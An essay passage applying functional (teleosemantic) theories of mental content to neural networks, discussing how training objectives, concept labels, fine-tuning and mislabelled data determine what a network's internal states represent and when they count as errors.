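The functional theories apply to the detector only if training gives its states functions. Those functions must come from a selection process that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, but the process need not be biological. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Papineau appeals to learning, Dretske to conditioning, and Justin Garson to any process that keeps some items and discards others. Gradient descent adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces training error, so it seems reasonable to include it too.

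A state can survive training without having a function. Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. In one counterexample, a man grips a live electric pole and can't let go because of the current. Conducting the current explains why his grip persists, but it isn't the grip's function. Similarly, a common type of network unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If that happens on every training example, the unit receives no correction and stays as it is, but outputting zero isn't its function. Wright later added that the effect must be beneficial, and for a network the obvious benefit is lower training error.

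Harding notes that a training objective is easier to specify than a biological function because engineers write it down. They can also write it before the network exists and use it for networks of any design, so it is an independent standard for final outputs.

A functional theory sets a much weaker standard for intermediate steps. The driving objective evaluates only the decision to stop or go, and 27 ways of assigning the concepts satisfy it perfectly. If each output represents whatever explains its success in training, the theory will tend to count all 27 as correct on the training scenes. It can still count an output as an error when a part breaks down or, in some versions, when a statue makes the car stop. But it can't show that the network should have separated pedestrians from red lights.

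Designers can fix this by including the concept in the training objective. If training also penalises wrong reports of red lights, as in concept bottleneck models, then reporting red lights becomes part of the module's function, and a module with a merged output fails to perform it. But this part of the standard comes from whoever chose the concept and labelled the pictures.

A theory of how anything comes to have content would be circular if it relied on designers, because their intentions already have content. Judging a module doesn't require such a theory. A speedometer should show the car's speed because its makers built it for that, and nobody has to explain how the makers' thoughts got their content. The standard for a module must come from outside the network's own activity. A list of concepts written before training meets that requirement, so the list can set the standard.

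The objective can also change. Harding points out that language models are usually pre-trained on one objective and later tuned on another. Similarly, penguins' flippers descend from wings that evolved for flight. Some philosophers therefore hold that only recent selection determines a part's function, but nobody has established what counts as recent for a network.

Whether a state is in error can depend on the model's task. Harding imagines GPT-3 reading that a doctor told a patient "he was unwell" and answering that the doctor was unwell, but naming the patient when the pronoun is "she". Harding hypothesizes that the model represents the doctor as male. This may help it predict the next word, its pre-training objective, if most doctors in the training text are men, but can cause mistakes if its task is to work out who was unwell.

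Even with a single objective, training can favour something the designers did not want. Suppose they want a detector for pedestrians and red lights, but the annotators label a scene "stop" whenever the recorded driver braked, and drivers often braked for puddles. Training then favours a detector that also responds to puddles. That response fits the function that training gave the detector, so a tester can call it an error only by appealing to the designers' specification.
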